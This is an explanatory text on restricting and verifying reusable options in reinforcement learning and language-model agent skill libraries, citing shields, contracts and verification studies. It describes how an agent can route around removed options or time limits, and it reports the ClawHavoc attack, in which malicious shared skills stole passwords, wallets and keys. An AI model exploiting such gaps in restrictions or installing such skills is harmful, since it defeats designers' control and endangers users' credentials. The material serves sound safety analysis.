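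A perfect record can be misleading when it covers only a few attempts. Twenty successes in 20 attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes roughly 300 attempts without a failure.

A person could read the 20 call records from a 1,000-step episode and then examine every step of a few calls. The inspector should choose some calls that had failures or unfamiliar starting states, and others at random. The random choices could reveal an option that reaches its subgoal while causing harm that nobody thought to measure, which nothing in the log would indicate.

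## Restricting and verifying what options may do

Suppose an inspector reads the taxi's log and finds that it often drives to B, which is next to a school, while the children are leaving. The designer wants to keep it away at those times, and can restrict the agent at several points:

| Restriction | Effect | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Navigate(B) | the high-level policy can't choose it | reach B with primitive actions or another option |
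| Take school-leaving time out of its initiation set | the option can't start then | start just before and arrive in the middle |
| Limit its duration to five steps | a long trip ends early | start the option again |
| Block every move into B at that time | no option can enter B | anything else, but all routes through B fail |
| Penalise entering B | training makes visits rarer | enter B when the reward outweighs the penalty |

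### Removing an option without removing the capability

Removing Navigate(B) may change little, even though it looks like the most drastic of these measures, because a taxi that keeps its primitive actions can still drive anywhere. It needs more decisions to get to B and may have to relearn the way, but it has an incentive to do so if passengers still pay to go there.

The taxi can sometimes still reach B even after also removing the primitive actions. If the shortest route to Y passes through B, Navigate(Y) takes the taxi through B, and an agent that can interrupt its options can stop there.

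An agent that blends options can also get around the removal of one. Barreto and colleagues' robot had three options for walking in directions 120 degrees apart. If each option's signal measures the distance walked in its direction, the three signals always add up to zero. After a designer deletes the third option, an agent that may use negative weights can still reconstruct its signal as e₃ = −e₁ − e₂ and try to walk in that direction, although it may walk less well than it did with the original option.

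Blocking primitive actions comes closest to removing a capability, because the block applies whichever option is running. But the designer has to define which actions to block, which is easy for "any move into B" on a grid and hard for "any movement that frightens a child".

### Penalties and shields

*Safe Option-Critic* (2018) takes the penalty approach. It extends the option-critic with a term for controllability, which favours states where the agent can predict its return well. The agent judges this by its temporal-difference error δ, the gap between its value estimate before a step and the corrected estimate after it. Roughly, it maximises

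$$Q - \psi\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$$

where ψ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one route always earns 8, and another earns 16 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 8, but the second route misses its average by 8 every time, which gives a squared error of 64. With ψ = 0.05, it scores 8 − 3.2 = 4.8, so the agent prefers the first. One test environment was a grid of four rooms with unsafe "frozen" squares.

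The controllability penalty discourages behavior with unpredictable outcomes, but it doesn't prevent harm that the agent can predict. If a taxi scrapes the same wall on every trip, the agent makes no prediction errors there, so the penalty doesn't discourage the scraping.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) restricts which options the agent chooses. A learned critic estimates how likely each option is to cause a safety violation from the current state, and the shield uses these estimates to steer the agent away from dangerous options. In one driving task, the critic gave high estimates to options that led into a military zone, or around a school during school hours.

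When the agent learned the critic while driving, it committed 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent with options, and 83% fewer than a version trained with an adjustable penalty. With a critic trained beforehand, violations were close to zero, because an untrained critic has to be trained on some violations before it can predict them. These figures come from a single map, but they suggest that restricting the choice of options can work much better than a penalty alone.

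### Contracts between options

A designer who has restricted an agent still needs to know whether the permitted options work together. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, approach this as engineers approach the parts of a machine. Each option c gets what amounts to a contract, with a set of entry states I, a set of exit states F, a time limit T and a probability p. The option must satisfy

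$$\Pr(\text{reach } F_c \text{ within } T_c \text{ steps} \mid \text{start in } s) \ge p_c \quad \text{for every } s \in I_c$$

The designer must also choose the entry and exit sets so that each option's exit set lies either entirely inside or entirely outside any other option's entry set. The options available next then don't depend on which exit state an option reaches.

The extended version, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023), proves that if every option meets its contract, the real agent completes the whole task at least as often as the planner's model predicts. In this small model, each option succeeds with probability p and otherwise sends the agent to a failure state.

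The proof goes through a plan one option at a time. Each option succeeds with probability at least p from every state where the previous option may end, so this minimum holds however often each of those states occurs. Multiplying the minimum probabilities gives a lower bound on the plan's probability of success. For a chain of five options to succeed 95% of the time, each needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/5), or about 99%.

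An option's guarantee must hold for every entry state. Suppose an option succeeds 99% of the time from one entry state and 90% from another. Its average success rate might be 94.5%, but its contract can guarantee only 90%, because the previous option may always end in the worse state.

### An agent that changed its route

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a labyrinth with 1,600 states, where each action had a 10% chance of going wrong. Some rooms contained lava, which ended the task in failure. The agent had 12 options for crossing rooms and had to reach the goal at least 95% of the time.

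The software first calculated the lowest success rate each option needed to meet the 95% target. It then trained the option furthest below its required rate, measured that option over 300 runs, and recalculated. Its first plan was a short route of four options through the lava rooms. One of them needed a success rate of about 97% but had reached only 88% after its full budget of 500,000 training steps, so the route would have missed the target even if the other three options had been perfect.

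The software then switched to a longer route that avoided the lava and used five options, each of which had to succeed about 99% of the time. Once the options had learned to do this, the whole agent succeeded more than 95% of the time, and its measured success rate stayed close to the predictions. The software did not train options that were on neither route.

Training the agent with options took under two million steps, compared with about 30 million for a flat agent. Neary and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair, because that agent was told where each option should start and end.

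They also tested reuse by building four labyrinths from the same six rooms. The agent rolled a ball through each labyrinth in a physics simulator. It trained three options for the first labyrinth, then reused two of them in the second and trained one more. It needed no new options for the fourth. Before the agent had taken a step there, the software calculated from the options' earlier success rates that the agent would meet the 95% target.

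### How much testing a contract needs

The theorem requires a minimum success rate over all entry states, but the 300 test runs started from randomly chosen ones, so they measure something closer to an average. Suppose an option has 100 entry states, succeeds from 99 of them and always fails from the other one. Random testing will estimate its success rate at about 99%, but if the previous option always ends in that state, the chain will never succeed. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, particularly in the ball version, where each option has infinitely many entry states.

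Even if every entry state is equally easy, the measured success rate is also subject to sampling error. An option that succeeds in 297 of 300 runs has a measured rate of 99%, but at the 95% confidence level its true failure rate could be as high as 2.6%. Five options with that failure rate would complete the chain only about 88% of the time. To be 95% confident that all five contracts hold, a designer could test each at the 99% confidence level, which would require about 460 runs per option without a failure.

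Mathematical certificates can replace this kind of sampling. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, the agent learns a policy for each subtask, together with a function used to prove how reliable the policy is. The function gives every state a non-negative number that falls on average at each step until the agent reaches its target. If the number is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in every unsafe state, the agent has at most a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching the target. The proof covers every entry state, but checking it requires a model of how the system moves.

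### When a guarantee is too loose to use

In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) tried to get guarantees for neural networks in rooms with no explicit model of the dynamics. An agent had to cross a grid of nine rooms while avoiding adversaries, some of which chased it from room to room. It learned four options, one for leaving a room in each direction, instead of the 36 it would have needed with separate options for each room.

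As it trained each option, the agent also learned a simplified model of the room. A planner used these models to choose exits, taking into account which door the agent had come in by. The accuracy of a model depends on its transition loss L, which compares its predictions of the next simplified state with what happens. On average over the states the agent visits, the gap between the model's prediction and the option's real value is at most

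$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}$$

About 15,000 simulated steps are enough to put an upper limit on L, to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee.

The measured losses ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. With γ = 0.99, even the smallest loss gives an upper limit of about 47 on the gap between the two numbers. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1 and the guarantee adds no information. To limit the gap to 0.1, the loss L would have to be about 0.001. The estimated losses may be pessimistic, because they also count ordinary randomness as error. For example, a perfect model of a coin toss would get an estimated loss of 0.5.

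Delgrange and colleagues then ran the options in larger grids than the nine rooms they had trained them in. In the discounted values below, reaching the goal after 100 steps counts as 0.37:

| Rooms | Lives | Success rate | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
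| 5 × 5 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The options were useful, since a flat agent with three lives couldn't learn to reach the goal in nine rooms. But reuse failed in the largest grid, and the models' predictions were much too high. With three lives in nine rooms, the predicted value was more than 40 times the measured one. The paper describes the predicted and measured values as close, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

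A later version, *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2025), adds tests with visual inputs and still presents the guarantees as the method's main advantage. The theorems show what must hold for separately trained options to be safe to combine, but a working agent can be far from meeting those conditions, as the 2024 experiments show.

### Where contracts stop applying

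Even a sound contract covers only the situations in its entry set. Delgrange and colleagues account for this because a planner may send the agent through some doors more often than in training. Their theorem holds only if training covers the states the agent will meet later, and it multiplies the error by a factor that depends on how much the entry probabilities have changed. If one entry state is 10% more common than in training and there are 100 states, this factor can be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. In their experiment, the adversaries' positions at entry could also differ from those in training.

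An option's side effects can invalidate its contract without any sign of failure. Suppose a delivery robot has an option for crossing a lobby that uses a fifth of its battery each time. The designer tests the option 460 times with a full battery and sees no failures. A plan that calls it six times without recharging will still fail, because the exit condition includes the robot's position but not its charge. Adding the charge to the entry and exit conditions would fix this, but the designer has to anticipate the problem.

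A contract also applies only to the version of the option that the designer tested. If each of 12 options was tested with 300 runs, retraining one means repeating 300 runs when the options have separate networks, but all 3,600 when they share a network, because the update could change every option.

The restrictions at the start of this section can have the same effect. If a shield blocks an action that an option normally uses, its old success rate no longer applies. A stop command can leave the agent outside every exit set, where no contract covers what it does next.

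### One repair, many tasks

Reuse makes both repairs and faults more important. Suppose 20 tasks each call Grasp three times, and one round of training raises its success rate from 90% to 99% wherever they call it. In each task, the chance that all three calls succeed rises from 73% to 97%.

A fault in a shared option also spreads to every task that uses it. If Grasp fails on wet cups, all 20 tasks may fail on the same rainy day, whereas 20 separately trained versions would probably not all have the same weakness. But a shared fault is easier to find. If it appears once in 1,000 calls and a single task makes 100 calls a month, the designer can expect to wait ten months to see it. With 20 such tasks sharing the option, it would appear about twice a month.

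Contracts make repairs safer, because the designer can replace an option with any version that meets the same contract and keep every guarantee that relied on it. This works only if the contracts hold for every entry state. For example, a new version of Grasp may end within its permitted exit states but often end in one that the old version rarely reached. If Lift passed its tests on average but fails from that state, repairing Grasp will break every task that uses both.

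### Language-model agents with option libraries

Some developers now give language-model agents libraries of reusable behaviours. *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats specialised sub-agents as options. Each combines a specification of its role, tools and limits with a language model that acts in a loop, a rule for when to stop, and a verifier that checks the result. A meta-agent, acting as the high-level policy, divides a task into parts and looks for a suitable sub-agent for each, and it can create one if it finds none.

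A new sub-agent enters the library if its result passes the verifier and it differs enough from existing entries. The system merges near-duplicates, removes sub-agents that are rarely useful or fail later checks, and records which model, prompt, tools and verifier each version used. In one run of 150 tasks, the library began with 123 sub-agents, shrank to about 80 when the system merged duplicates, and ended at 86. The meta-agent reused existing sub-agents 276 times and created 51 new ones.

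Wu and colleagues tested LAGO on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent has to fix. With the same fixed language model in both roles, it solved 58.6% of them. On a subset of 150, they reran two other agent programs with that model:

| Agent program | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, a single simple loop | 49.3% |
| Terminus 2 | 57.3% |
| LAGO | 60.3% |

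Each figure is uncertain by about eight percentage points, so LAGO's lead over Terminus 2 could easily be due to chance. The last figure can't be exact, since 90 solved problems would be 60.0% and 91 would be 60.7%. The programs had unequal computing budgets.

In a smaller test, LAGO solved 30 of 50 problems with its library and 24 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Disabling every stored sub-agent left most of the capability in place because the underlying model could still use its tools directly. Deleting a single sub-agent may restrict the system even less, because the rule for new entries compares them with the current library, so a replacement for the deleted one would count as novel.

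These sub-agents also lack several properties that make formal options verifiable. LAGO's definition has no initiation set, and the meta-agent chooses by comparing descriptions, which doesn't establish where a sub-agent will succeed. LAGO also has no model of where each sub-agent ends and how likely it is to get there, so the planner can't calculate the success rate of a chain. All the sub-agents depend on the same language model, so changing that model could change them all.

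The verifier partly makes up for this by checking each result, but it isn't a contract. Even with a perfect verifier, a sub-agent that works half the time has a 50% chance of passing on its first task and entering the library. If the verifier accepted every correct result and a fifth of the wrong ones, it would accept one wrong result from that sub-agent for every five correct ones.

The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Jiang, Li et al., 2026) covers a wider range of such behaviours under the name "agentic skills". A skill has counterparts to the three parts of a formal option, plus an interface through which other programs can call it. The policy may be code, written instructions or a trained controller, and it may call other skills. This makes skills easy to combine, but a designer who forbids one skill has to check whether a permitted skill can call it.

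In a benchmark cited by the survey, skills that people selected and checked raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. The survey attributes the drop to the incorrect or overly specific rules that self-written skills can store. A growing skill library is therefore not evidence that an agent is becoming more capable, and checking what enters the library seems to matter a great deal.

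When users share skills, a fault in one skill can affect everyone who installs it, not just one agent's tasks. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a large online marketplace. They stole passwords stored in browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that programs use to access online services. Measuring success rates would not have exposed these skills, because a skill can steal a password while completing its advertised task.

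The survey discusses records of where a skill came from, different levels of trust, and sandboxes that limit what a skill can reach while it runs. A sandbox works like a block on primitive actions. If it prevents access to stored passwords, no skill inside it can steal them, regardless of its description. But it also disables any legitimate skill that needs them to log in.
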